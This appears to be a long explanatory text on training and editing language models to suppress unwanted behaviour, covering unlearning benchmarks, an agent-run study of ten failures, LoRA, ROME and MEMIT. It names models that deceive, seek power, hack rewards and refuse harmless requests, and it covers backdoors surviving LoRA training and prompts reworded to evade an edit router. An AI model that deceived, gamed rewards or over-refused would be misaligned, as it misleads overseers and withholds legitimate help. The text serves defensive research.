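*Simplicity Prevails* (NeurIPS 2025) compares most of these objectives on two benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE. Forget quality on TOFU is a p-value from a test of whether the model differs from one retrained without the forgotten authors. A value near 1 is ideal, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. The MUSE columns give scores on questions about news articles the model should forget and others it should remember.

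| Method | TOFU forget quality | TOFU general performance | MUSE: articles to forget | MUSE: articles to remember |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.62 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.62 | 33.3 | 53.8 |
| "I don't know" (SFT) | below 0.01 | 0.57 | not tested | not tested |
| Gradient ascent | below 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | below 0.01 | 0.56 | 31.3 | 28.2 |
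| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 56.9 | 37.6 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 44.8 | 39.7 |

NPO looks excellent on TOFU but much less so on MUSE. There, it nearly eliminated the model's ability to continue, word for word, the articles it was meant to forget (the score fell from 58.3 to 2.5), but the model could still answer most of the questions about them. Lowering the probability of a particular text has little effect on the knowledge behind it. All the methods tested on MUSE also made the model lose a good deal of what it was supposed to remember.

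The surveys agree that gradient ascent is unstable. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call it "notoriously unstable at scale" and credit NPO with slowing the collapse. The surveys agree less about which method is best, because the ranking depends on the score used. In a matched comparison on TOFU described in the survey by Xu and colleagues, SimNPO beats RMU on a combined score for memorisation, privacy and general performance. GradDiff does badly because of its poor privacy score, but moves ahead if privacy is left out. Privacy here means that nobody can detect whether the model once trained on the data. That doesn't matter to a developer who wants to stop a model being rude, so the ranking without privacy is more relevant to them.

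### Ten behaviours and 1,601 training methods

Forgetting made-up authors is a very different task from learning not to flatter people. Chen and colleagues tested training methods on behaviours directly. They had Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, try to reduce ten failures in small open models, with five agents working on each failure. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the target model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, saw the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. A monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or took answers from a stronger model.

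| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model | Median training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's stated belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 430–470 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request inside an attack prompt | Phi-4-mini | 900 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data or tool output | Qwen3.5-2B | 1,490 |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 430–470 |
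| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 430–470 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 2,800 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape the text | Olmo-3-7B | 300 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | 350 |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 1,000 |
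| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | Olmo-3-7B | 2,010 |

The main score measures how much of the gap to a perfect result training closes. For example, going from 0.6 to 0.9 on a benchmark closes 75% of the gap, and going from 0.5 to 0.6 closes 20%. The study takes the geometric mean of three to five such figures, which for these two would be √(0.75 × 0.20), or 39%. The score is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

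All ten failures became less frequent. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% of the gap, with deception at 82%. Each figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat. More convincingly, the top method for every failure also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. Most of the gains also persisted in simulated conversations designed to provoke the behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

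Of the 1,601 proposals, 56% used SFT as the main training method and 28% used preference optimisation (DPO and similar methods). A retain term appeared in 63%, and an unlikelihood term in 19%. The choice of method varied by failure. For power seeking, 95% of proposals used preference optimisation. For jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, the agents began with SFT and switched to preference optimisation once that scored better.

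SFT was enough to suppress deception. The winning method trained a LoRA module on the model's own answers to factual questions. Some prompts pressed the model to say something false, and the training target was the answer it gave without that pressure. Other prompts came in pairs that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. The model learned to correct the false statement and affirm the true one, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything.

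The same approach failed on sycophancy. Chen and colleagues reran the search there with restrictions on what the agents could use.

| Allowed methods | Share of the sycophancy gap closed |
|---|---|
| SFT on public datasets | 6.0% |
| SFT on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| SFT on any permitted data, plus a KL term | 18.7% |
| No restriction | 26.4% |

Besides protecting the retain set, the KL term could train the model to make the same predictions with the user's opinion in the prompt as a frozen copy makes without it. This probably helps because it gives the model a target probability for every token, including the flattering ones, whereas SFT gives it one reply to imitate. The unrestricted winner also steered the frozen copy's activations away from sycophancy before training the model on the copy's predictions.

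Plain SFT reduced flattery about users' work, closing around 40% of the gap on that benchmark. On personal disputes, where users ask whether they were in the wrong, it closed less than 2%, compared with 33% for the unrestricted method. These results favour a richer objective for the harder kind of sycophancy, although each row in the table comes from a single search on one small model, and Chen and colleagues didn't repeat the held-out tests for it.

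To check for side effects, they ran every trained model on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school maths problems and 200 prompts with explicit instructions, such as a required format. They rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. With so few questions, a drop of about 11 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and maths scores fell by 10 points after the training against reward hacking. Anthropic's summary says the fixes work "without degrading capabilities", which is too generous. The paper itself says the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that nothing changed.

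Those three tests also can't detect whether a model has become safer by refusing more requests. Chen and colleagues added a check for this when they ran the search on two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and targeted ten failures at once. They also rejected models whose output had become incoherent, because a judge wouldn't mark such text as harmful. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best method to pass every check scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0, but the model it produced refused harmless requests significantly more often than the original. Of the 73 methods rejected in that run, 69 failed the refusal check.

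Optimising for a single benchmark can produce models that do poorly on other tests or refuse harmless requests. One team of agents that saw scores from only one prompt-injection test closed 71% of the gap on that test but only 2% on a second, and its model did worse on a third than before training. In a similar jailbreak experiment, the methods that failed the refusal check closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark, compared with 29% for those that passed, but some of the resulting models complied with as few as 6% of harmless requests.

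## LoRA: limiting the update to small added matrices

The training objective determines which way the weights move. A developer can also restrict which parameters training can change, and LoRA is the most popular way to do this. It reduces the resources needed for training, but it limits side effects less than the small number of trained parameters suggests.

### How the added matrices work

*LoRA* (2021) introduced the method because retraining and storing all 175 billion weights of GPT-3 for every new task was too expensive. LoRA freezes an original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

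W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B is m by r and A is r by n. The developer chooses the rank r, usually a small number, and the constant α, which scales the update. For an input vector x, the product computes

BAx = (a₁·x)b₁ + (a₂·x)b₂ + … + (aᵣ·x)bᵣ

where the a's are the rows of A and the b's are the columns of B. Each pair measures how far the input points in one direction and adds a matching amount of another vector to the output. This is much like the keys and values of an MLP layer, except that there are only r pairs and no function f that could switch a pair off.

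Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model begins with its original weights, W′ = W. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change. This is because the gradient for B is (α/r)GAᵀ and the gradient for A is (α/r)BᵀG, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W′, and both are zero when A and B are zero. When only B starts at zero, the first step changes B, and A starts to change after that.

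Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, adjusts 16,777,216 numbers in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in models with seven or eight billion weights. At rank 8, B and A have 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers each, so LoRA trains 65,536, or 0.39% as many. This saves a lot of memory, because training software stores a gradient and some running averages for every number it trains. It saves less computation. According to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning, because each example still has to pass forwards and backwards through the frozen weights.

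Afterwards the developer can merge the adapter, by calculating W′ and saving it in place of W, and the model then runs as fast as before. A separate adapter is easier to withdraw. (One can also train an adapter to produce the unwanted behaviour and then subtract it.)

### Choosing the settings

An adapter's rank limits how much it can learn. Thinking Machines cite an estimate that networks can store about two bits per weight, and put the information in typical training text at about one bit per token. By these figures, 450 replies of 200 tokens contain about 90,000 bits, and a rank-8 adapter on a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can store about 131,000. This crude estimate suggests that rank 8 on a few matrices is enough for a typical suppression dataset. Teaching a model something new takes more capacity. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), Llama-2-7B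 solved 36% of the test problems after four passes through a set of programming exercises at rank 16, and 50% at rank 256.

The scaling constant α affects the size of the update more than rank does, as *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) explains. With Adam, the usual optimiser, doubling α and halving the learning rate for B leaves training essentially unchanged, so there is little point in tuning both α and the learning rate. Common choices are α = 32 and α = 2r. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared α = 2r with a fixed α of 8. They found that models trained with either setting learned the task equally well, but those with α = 8 forgot more of their earlier abilities.

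Early users of LoRA adapted only the attention matrices. Thinking Machines got clearly better results by adapting the MLP layers instead, even when the attention adapters had a higher rank to make the number of trained weights about equal. Adapting both worked no better than adapting the MLP layers alone. This is a reason to start with the MLP layers, but the tests measured how well a model learned general instructions and reasoning. Suppressing one behaviour may need only a few matrices, and choosing them by their effect on that behaviour can work better than choosing them by type, as the work on package names below suggests.

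The learning rate sets the size of each step. In Thinking Machines' tests on 14 models, the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The adapter has little effect at first because B starts at zero, so they suggest 15 times for runs of fewer than about 100 steps, though on weaker evidence. Suppression runs are often short, so 15 times is a useful starting point. But these rates are chosen for how well the model learns, and a lower rate usually does less damage. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that lower rates preserve more of the features a model learned in its original training.

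*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) found that simply lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting but left the model worse at the new task. The paper instead proposes making the rate inversely proportional to the square root of the loss on each batch, so a batch with a loss of 4 gets half the rate of a batch with a loss of 1. This keeps the steps small early on, when the model is furthest from the target and each update can do the most harm.

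Shuttleworth and colleagues found that forgetting kept increasing with more training steps after accuracy on the new task had stopped improving. A developer should therefore save the adapter at intervals and keep the earliest version that passes the validation tests. Small batches are also worth trying, because Thinking Machines found that large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning in some settings, and that raising the rank didn't help.

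### Why a low-rank update isn't a local one

A rank-8 update can only add combinations of eight vectors to a matrix's output. But it adds something for every input that isn't exactly perpendicular to all eight rows of A, which in practice means nearly every token of every prompt. If a row of A points in a direction that most text shares, even a rank-1 update will affect prompts unrelated to the behaviour being suppressed.

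*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (2024) reports an experiment in which random matrices of ranks 4 to 256 were added to a model. The damage depended on the size of the added matrix and not on its rank. Trained low-rank adapters tended to line up with the strongest direction in the original weight matrix more than random updates of the same rank would. So training seems to steer a small adapter towards directions that the model relies on heavily.

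Keeping the update's effects local requires near misses in the training data and a retain term in the loss. Without them, even a small adapter can do a lot of harm, and training on narrow examples sometimes makes a model misbehave broadly.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

In the programming experiment, full fine-tuning and LoRA at rank 256 both solved 50% of the test problems. Full fine-tuning did more damage to the model's average score on commonsense and science questions, which fell to 41%, compared with 51% for LoRA at rank 64. On maths the difference almost disappeared (56% for full fine-tuning against 57% for LoRA at rank 256). With billions of tokens of new text instead of exercises, LoRA learned clearly less than full fine-tuning at every rank Biderman and colleagues tried. Thinking Machines agree that LoRA learns less on very large datasets, but found no gap on small and medium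 ones once they had tuned the learning rate and adapted all the layers. Suppression datasets are small, so LoRA's limited capacity is rarely a reason to avoid it.

The evidence that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning is weaker. Biderman and colleagues (2024) found that it did, but they compared the methods at the learning rate where each learned best. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared them across a range of rates on GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. For any LoRA model, they could find a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, provided that fine-tuning used the same optimiser as the model's original training. They could also reproduce the 2024 result by looking only at each method's best rate for learning. Much of LoRA's apparent advantage may therefore come from comparing it with full fine-tuning at too high a rate.

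Studies conflict on whether LoRA reduces forgetting when a model is trained on several tasks in turn. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that forgetting in BERT, a small older model, was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, although final accuracy was lower with LoRA (59.5% against 64.5%). Shuttleworth and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a similar model, RoBERTa, on six tasks and merged each adapter into the weights before starting the next task. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Merging adapters may therefore also cause forgetting when a developer suppresses several behaviours one after another.

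Shuttleworth and colleagues also looked for a cause in the weights. One can write any matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each piece responds to inputs along one direction (v), writes along another (u) and has a strength σ. The sum lists the pieces from strongest to weakest. After full fine-tuning, the ten strongest pieces of each matrix were nearly the same as before. After LoRA, some of the ten wrote in a direction unlike any in the original matrix. The team calls these intruder dimensions. They appeared at ranks up to at least 256 in Llama-2-7B, but not at rank 2,048, where the update is free to spread out.

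In a RoBERTa model, the number of intruders correlated almost perfectly with forgetting (0.97) but had no significant relation to accuracy on the new task. In a Llama model trained on maths, shrinking the top intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by 0.1%. Shrinking original pieces of similar strength made the forgetting worse, so the intruders do seem to be responsible.

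In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) reported a compatible result for six kinds of adapter. Restoring the strongest pieces of each matrix to their original state undid more forgetting than restoring weaker ones. In *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026), a penalty that spread the update over more directions improved both learning and retention. None of these experiments involved suppressing a behaviour. Shrinking an intruder after suppression training might bring the behaviour back, so the suppression tests should be rerun afterwards.

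Dozens of LoRA variants exist, and their claimed advantages deserve some suspicion. Li and colleagues checked 64 papers introducing such variants and found only seven that clearly tuned the learning rate separately for the new method and its main baseline, trying at least three rates for each on validation data. In their own tuned comparison, plain LoRA limited forgetting most consistently. DoRA, which trains the length and direction of each row separately, usually scored slightly higher on the new task but forgot somewhat more. Plain LoRA therefore seems the sensible default for suppression.

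A developer may also want the model to forget something. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model to appear in response to a trigger, such as a rare word. According to *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), later training on an ordinary task tends to overwrite a backdoor if it updates all the weights, but LoRA often leaves the backdoor in place. A developer using LoRA therefore can't rely on training with good examples to remove a bad behaviour as a side effect, and has more reason to include the bad replies in the loss.

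### Why fine-tuning got a bad name as an editor

Researchers in model editing long treated fine-tuning as a weak baseline. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes fine-tuning's poor results to the way editing studies ran it. These studies usually trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved to the next and never went back, which the paper calls depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, meaning it goes through the whole dataset several times in shuffled order.

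They taught Llama-3-8B 1,000 facts with depth-first training and with breadth-first training. After depth-first training, the model retained 96% of the last fifth of the facts but only 51% of the first fifth, because later edits had overwritten earlier ones. After breadth-first training, it retained 97% to 99% of every fifth. The table gives the overall scores for FT-M, which tunes weights directly in a chosen part of the model, and AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training. General ability is the average score on five standard tests, where the unedited model scores 57.3%.

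| Method | Order | Reliability | Generalisation | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Depth-first | 75.3% | 67.2% | 28.3% |
| FT-M | Breadth-first | 99.7% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| AdaLoRA | Depth-first | 3.8% | 3.3% | 44.8% |
| AdaLoRA | Breadth-first | 90.5% | 69.7% | 49.9% |

General ability was still well below the original, partly because training updated the weights after every example. With FT-M, averaging the gradient over a batch preserved much more of that ability. Almost all of the 160 places tried for tuning in Llama-3-8B could store the new facts. Tuning a whole layer helped the edits carry over to rewordings, while tuning one MLP matrix in a later layer did less damage.

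Their final method trains one such matrix or layer, without LoRA. After 3,000 edits, Llama-3-8B scored 99.0% on reliability and 57.0% on general ability. After 100,000 edits, a 72-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% on reliability, and its general ability fell from 64.8% to 62.5%. The method's weak point is generalisation, which was only 12% for one model and dataset.

These edits changed facts, but training on a suppression dataset can cause the same overwriting. Training on a flattering reply about an essay until the model stops giving it, and only then moving on to business plans, would risk this. Shuffling the prompts and mixing in retained ones is an easy precaution.

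The choice of training examples also matters. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Pure Fine-Tuning*, used LoRA to make 10,000 factual edits to GPT-J. They calculated the loss only on the answer, not on the prompt, and added 15 variants of the prompt and 20 unrelated facts for every edit. Generalisation rose from 59% to 94% and locality from 37% to 72%, about level with the specialised editor MEMIT. But the model's text became much more repetitive, with its score for varied wording falling from 626 to 352. This problem can be hard to notice in short factual answers, but it matters to a developer suppressing flattery, who needs the model to write good long replies.

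### BOUND, a LoRA edit against invented packages

BOUND, Liu and colleagues' fix for invented package names, combines several of these ideas. They tested it on three open models, DeepSeekCoder, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They collected prompts asking for Python packages and gave each prompt to every model five times. A name counted as real if it was in PyPI and had at least one release before the end of the model's training data. Liu and colleagues kept the prompts for which more than half of the answers contained an invented name, which left between 609 and 1,134 per model. They used four separate sets of 50 prompts for editing and the rest for testing.

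The next step is to decide where to put the adapters. Each transformer layer has seven candidate matrices, four in attention and three in the MLP, which makes 224 in Llama-3.1-8B. For every editing prompt, BOUND calculates a risk score at the start of the answer:

R = S(scores of tokens from invented names) − λ × S(scores of tokens from real names)

where S is a smooth version of the maximum and λ is a constant. It then multiplies each weight by the gradient of R with respect to that weight, ignores the sign and averages over the matrix. A high average means that small proportional changes to the matrix would shift the model's preference between invented and real names. BOUND picks the five matrices with the highest averages over all the prompts.

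Those five get adapters with r = 8 and α = 16. Training goes through the 50 prompts three times, one prompt per step, at a learning rate of 0.0002. The loss has three parts:

loss = 1.0 × SFT loss on real names + 0.15 × unlikelihood loss on invented names + 0.03 × KL term

The real names come from the model's own five answers, so nobody has to write an ideal list. The unlikelihood loss applies to an entire invented name, so the loss on real names has to restore the probability of any beginning that real and invented names share. The KL term covers questions about the real packages and the original prompts, where it discourages the model from just memorising the format of the training answers.

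The results for Llama-3.1-8B on prompts it hadn't been trained on show why one score isn't enough. Wang and colleagues developed the editing method DINM to reduce toxic answers.

| Method | Answers with an invented package | Share of packages that are invented | Answers with a real package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 83.7% | 43.0% | 81.8% |
| BOUND | 40.3% | 19.6% | 83.5% |
| Full fine-tuning on real names | 55.9% | 35.5% | 82.7% |
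| MEMIT | 73.9% | 38.7% | 83.0% |
| DINM | 3.9% | 5.9% | 25.9% |
| ROME | 15.9% | 43.3% | 1.5% |

DINM and ROME look best in the first column because the edited models had mostly stopped naming real packages. BOUND gives the best balance. Across the three models, it cut the share of invented packages from 44% to 15%. But 31% of answers to these difficult prompts contained at least one invented name, so a programmer would still need to check the package names against the registry.

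The benefit partly carried over to other tasks. The share of invented package names fell by 34% when the models wrote installation commands, but by only 13% when they wrote code, where the names appear in import lines. Full fine-tuning made Llama stop producing usable installation commands.

Liu and colleagues also removed one component at a time and tested each version on 100 unseen prompts per model. These are averages over the three models:

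| Version | Share of packages that are invented | Answers with a real package |
|---|---|---|
| Complete BOUND | 15.1% | 82.5% |
| Five random matrices | 21.5% | 73.0% |
| No loss on real names | 3.3% | 15.1% |
| No unlikelihood loss | 56.5% | 45.4% |
| No KL term | 56.4% | 40.0% |

Choosing the matrices carefully helps, but the loss matters far more. Without the loss on real names, the models nearly stopped recommending real packages. Without the unlikelihood loss or the KL term, they invented a larger share of package names than the unedited models did on the full test set. The KL term has a surprisingly large effect for a weight of only 0.03.

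An edit took under two minutes, including choosing the matrices. The adapters averaged 731 kilobytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for a fully fine-tuned model. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the share of correct first attempts changed by between −1.4 and +0.6 percentage points.

The main weakness is that the scoring counts a package as real if it exists, whether or not it suits the task. A model that answered every question with "numpy", a popular package for numerical work, would get perfect marks in all three columns. Before relying on BOUND, a developer should check whether the real packages it recommends are useful for the weather prompt and others like it.

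### Adapters that switch on only for some prompts

A merged adapter acts on every prompt. Several editing methods instead leave the original model unchanged and add a router, a component that determines whether a prompt falls within the scope of an edit.

SERAC keeps its edits in a list and sends prompts it classifies as in scope to a second model, which answers in line with the stored edit. GRACE stores pairs of keys and vectors. If the activations for a new prompt come within a set distance of a key, GRACE replaces them with that key's vector. WISE puts its edits in an auxiliary memory module. Other methods keep a collection of LoRA adapters and choose between them.

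*Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, SoLA. It trains a new adapter for each batch of edits and then freezes it. It stores the activation vectors at the last token of the training prompts as keys. For a new prompt, SoLA finds the key nearest to the prompt's last-token vector and switches on that key's adapter if the distance is less than 0.01. Otherwise the original model answers. Deleting an edit's keys undoes that edit exactly, which is hard to do with merged weights.

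Freezing the keys avoids a fault in an earlier method, MELO, which groups similar edits and moves the centre of each group as new edits arrive. A prompt that was nearest to the right group can then end up nearest to another. Luo and colleagues found that moving the centres more often led to more mismatched adapters and lower accuracy on both edited and unedited material. In their main comparison, on classifying court documents, SoLA scored slightly higher than MELO, with 97% on edited documents and 95% on others, against 96% and 92%. GRACE scored 81% and 82%, and SERAC 33% and 41%.

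WISE also did badly in Yang and colleagues' tests, where its reliability after 3,000 factual edits was between 4% and 38%, depending on the model and dataset. Both sets of results come from teams promoting a rival method, but they suggest that routing gets difficult as edits accumulate.

If a router misses an in-scope prompt, the user gets the original behaviour in full, however good the adapter is. The router can also activate the adapter on a prompt outside the scope and change an answer that was fine, as happened when SERAC's classifier reacted to the name of an edited subject. Widening the distance threshold reduces misses but increases false activations. SoLA's strict threshold could be a problem for harmful requests, because an attacker can keep rewording a prompt until it is too far from every key.

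Behaviours are also harder to route than facts. A question about the capital of Namibia is recognisable from its wording, but flattery can occur in response to almost any prompt in which users mention their own work or opinions. Similarly, nothing in the weather prompt indicates that the model is about to invent a package. The router would have to switch the adapter on for every request that might call for a package, so the adapter itself would still have to distinguish real packages from invented ones. Routing makes most sense for a behaviour tied to a recognisable subject, such as a forbidden topic. Even then, training the adapter on near misses is still worthwhile, so that a routing mistake does little harm.

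## Locating and rewriting the weights behind a response

Fine-tuning changes weights through many small steps of gradient descent. A developer using ROME or one of the methods that followed it instead finds where in the model an answer comes from and calculates the change needed there. This works well for single facts, but a habit such as flattery is a much less specific target.

### Causal tracing

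Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find out which activations carry a fact. It corrupts the subject of a prompt and then tests which activations can restore the answer. The prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" needs three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the software saves every activation. In the trace that Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) show in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, "Seattle" had a probability of 92.3%.
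2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" fell to 0.1%.
3. In the restored run, the noise is still there, but the software overwrites the vector at one token and one layer with the saved clean version. The later layers then compute as usual.

The score for that token and layer is the recovery:

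indirect effect = P("Seattle" with noise and one clean vector) − P("Seattle" with noise)

Repeating the third run for every token and every layer gives a map of where the information passes.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, already completed correctly. Adding noise to the subject's token embeddings lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a vector at the end of the prompt to its original value raised the probability, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there. Unexpectedly, restoring one vector in layer 15 at the last token of the subject ("le" in "Needle") also recovered 8.7 percentage points.

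To find out which part of a layer was responsible, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* restored MLP and attention outputs separately. It restored ten neighbouring layers at a time because a single layer's output had almost no effect. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs. When the MLP outputs were held at their corrupted values, restoring vectors in the lowest layers no longer helped. The paper concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject while processing the end of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

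The decisive token in a name isn't always the last one. It was "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric". Such names are a problem for ROME, which always edits at the last token.

### How ROME calculates its update

ROME (rank-one model editing) changes W, the second matrix of one MLP layer. In the earlier description, W held the values v₁ to vₙ, and the coefficients m₁ to mₙ set how much of each value to add. ROME instead treats the whole list of coefficients as a single key, k, and the layer's output, Wk, as the value stored under that key.

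To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME first computes the key for the subject, k∗. It runs the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts, reads the coefficients at the last subject token each time and averages them. The random texts make the key depend less on what comes before the name.

Next it finds the target value, v∗, by freezing all the weights and using gradient descent to adjust the layer's output at that token until the model answers "Paris". A KL term keeps the predictions for "The Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

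The last step is to change W so that k∗ produces v∗ while the other keys keep their values as far as possible. Put the existing keys in the columns of a matrix K and their values in the columns of V. If W is already the best least-squares fit to them, then

WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

C is the covariance of ordinary keys (without subtracting the mean). Its entries are large in directions that many keys share. The new matrix W′ should fit the old pairs as well as it can while satisfying W′k∗ = v∗ exactly. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector Λ, gives

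W′C = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ, so the change is ΔW = Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ. The requirement W′k∗ = v∗ then fixes Λ, and the result is

ΔW = (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The first bracket is what the old output lacks. The second determines how strongly each input calls up the missing part.

A small example shows what C does. Suppose a layer has stored four keys equal to (1, 0) and one equal to (0, 1), so that C = diag(4, 1), and W is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The edit should make k∗ = (1, 1) produce v∗ = (3, 1). Then:

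- v∗ − Wk∗ = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)
- C⁻¹k∗ = (0.25, 1)
- k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗ = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25
- ΔW = (2, 0)ᵀ(0.25, 1) / 1.25 = [[0.4, 1.6], [0, 0]]

| Key | Output before | Output after | Size of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), edited | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 2 |
| (1, 0), common | (1, 0) | (1.4, 0) | 0.4 |
| (0, 1), rare | (0, 1) | (1.6, 1) | 1.6 |

The edit produces exactly the intended output, and it shifts the output for the more common key a quarter as much as for the rarer one. A cruder update, [[1, 1], [0, 0]], would also turn (1, 1) into (3, 1), but it would shift the output for each stored key by 1. Over the five stored keys, the squared shifts total 5 for the crude update and 3.2 for ROME's.

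ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text, so it protects the kinds of key that are common in Wikipedia. An edit may do most of its damage to the layer's outputs for keys that are rare in the sample, so a developer editing a coding assistant would do better to estimate C from code and questions about code.

ΔW has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA update, but it comes from a formula instead of training. Like a LoRA update, it affects nearly every input to some degree.

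### How well ROME edits facts

Meng and colleagues built a test called CounterFact from 21,919 false statements. An edit succeeds if the model then rates the false answer as more probable than the true one. For neighbouring subjects, the true answer should stay on top. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

| Method | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
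| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on the size of the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

One edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. After this edit with ROME, the model credited Curie with inventing a vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy, a mistake the unedited model also made. After the same edit with MEND, the model described Millikan as working in medicine too.

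ROME has limits even with facts. Editing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when someone asks for Seattle's most famous landmark. Fifteen volunteers found ROME's texts more consistent with the new fact than those from size-limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. A forum post, *But is it really in Rome?*, warns that the edits are more finicky than the paper suggests and that readers could infer too much from them.

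### Many facts at once

MEND, an earlier method, uses a second network trained on many sample edits to predict weight changes. For a new edit, this network takes the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use, broken down into smaller factors, and transforms it into a weight change meant to be more precise. Each edit is quick, but the second network must be trained first, and it may do badly on edits unlike those it was trained on.

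MEMIT, described in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), needs no second network and can write thousands of facts together. It spreads each edit over several MLP layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, so that no layer has to change very much. For each fact, it first finds a vector that would make the model give the new answer if the vector replaced the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 8. Together, the six layers have to supply the difference between this vector and the current one.

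MEMIT then works upwards from layer 3. The first layer aims to supply a sixth of the change. MEMIT runs the edited model again, because changing one layer alters the input to all the later ones, and the next layer aims for a fifth of what is still missing. The last one aims for all that remains. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the update for each layer:

ΔW = (M − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

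Here K holds the keys of all the new facts, M holds their wanted values, and C is the covariance of the old keys.

Unlike ROME, this formula balances fitting the new associations against preserving the old ones. With the numbers above, it gives ΔW = [[0.22, 0.89], [0, 0]], so the edited key produces (2.11, 1) instead of (3, 1). The outputs for the stored keys also change only about half as much as under ROME. This compromise makes sense with thousands of edits, because some of the new keys will be nearly identical and fitting all of them exactly could require enormous weight changes.

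The developer chooses a constant to multiply C by. A larger constant protects old keys better but weakens the edits. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) used a constant of 15,000 for GPT-J and estimated C from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Making 10,000 edits took about nine hours.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to leave the preserved keys completely undisturbed. It multiplies the update by a projection matrix P chosen so that Pk = 0 for every preserved key k. The edited layer then computes

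(W + ΔW P)k = Wk

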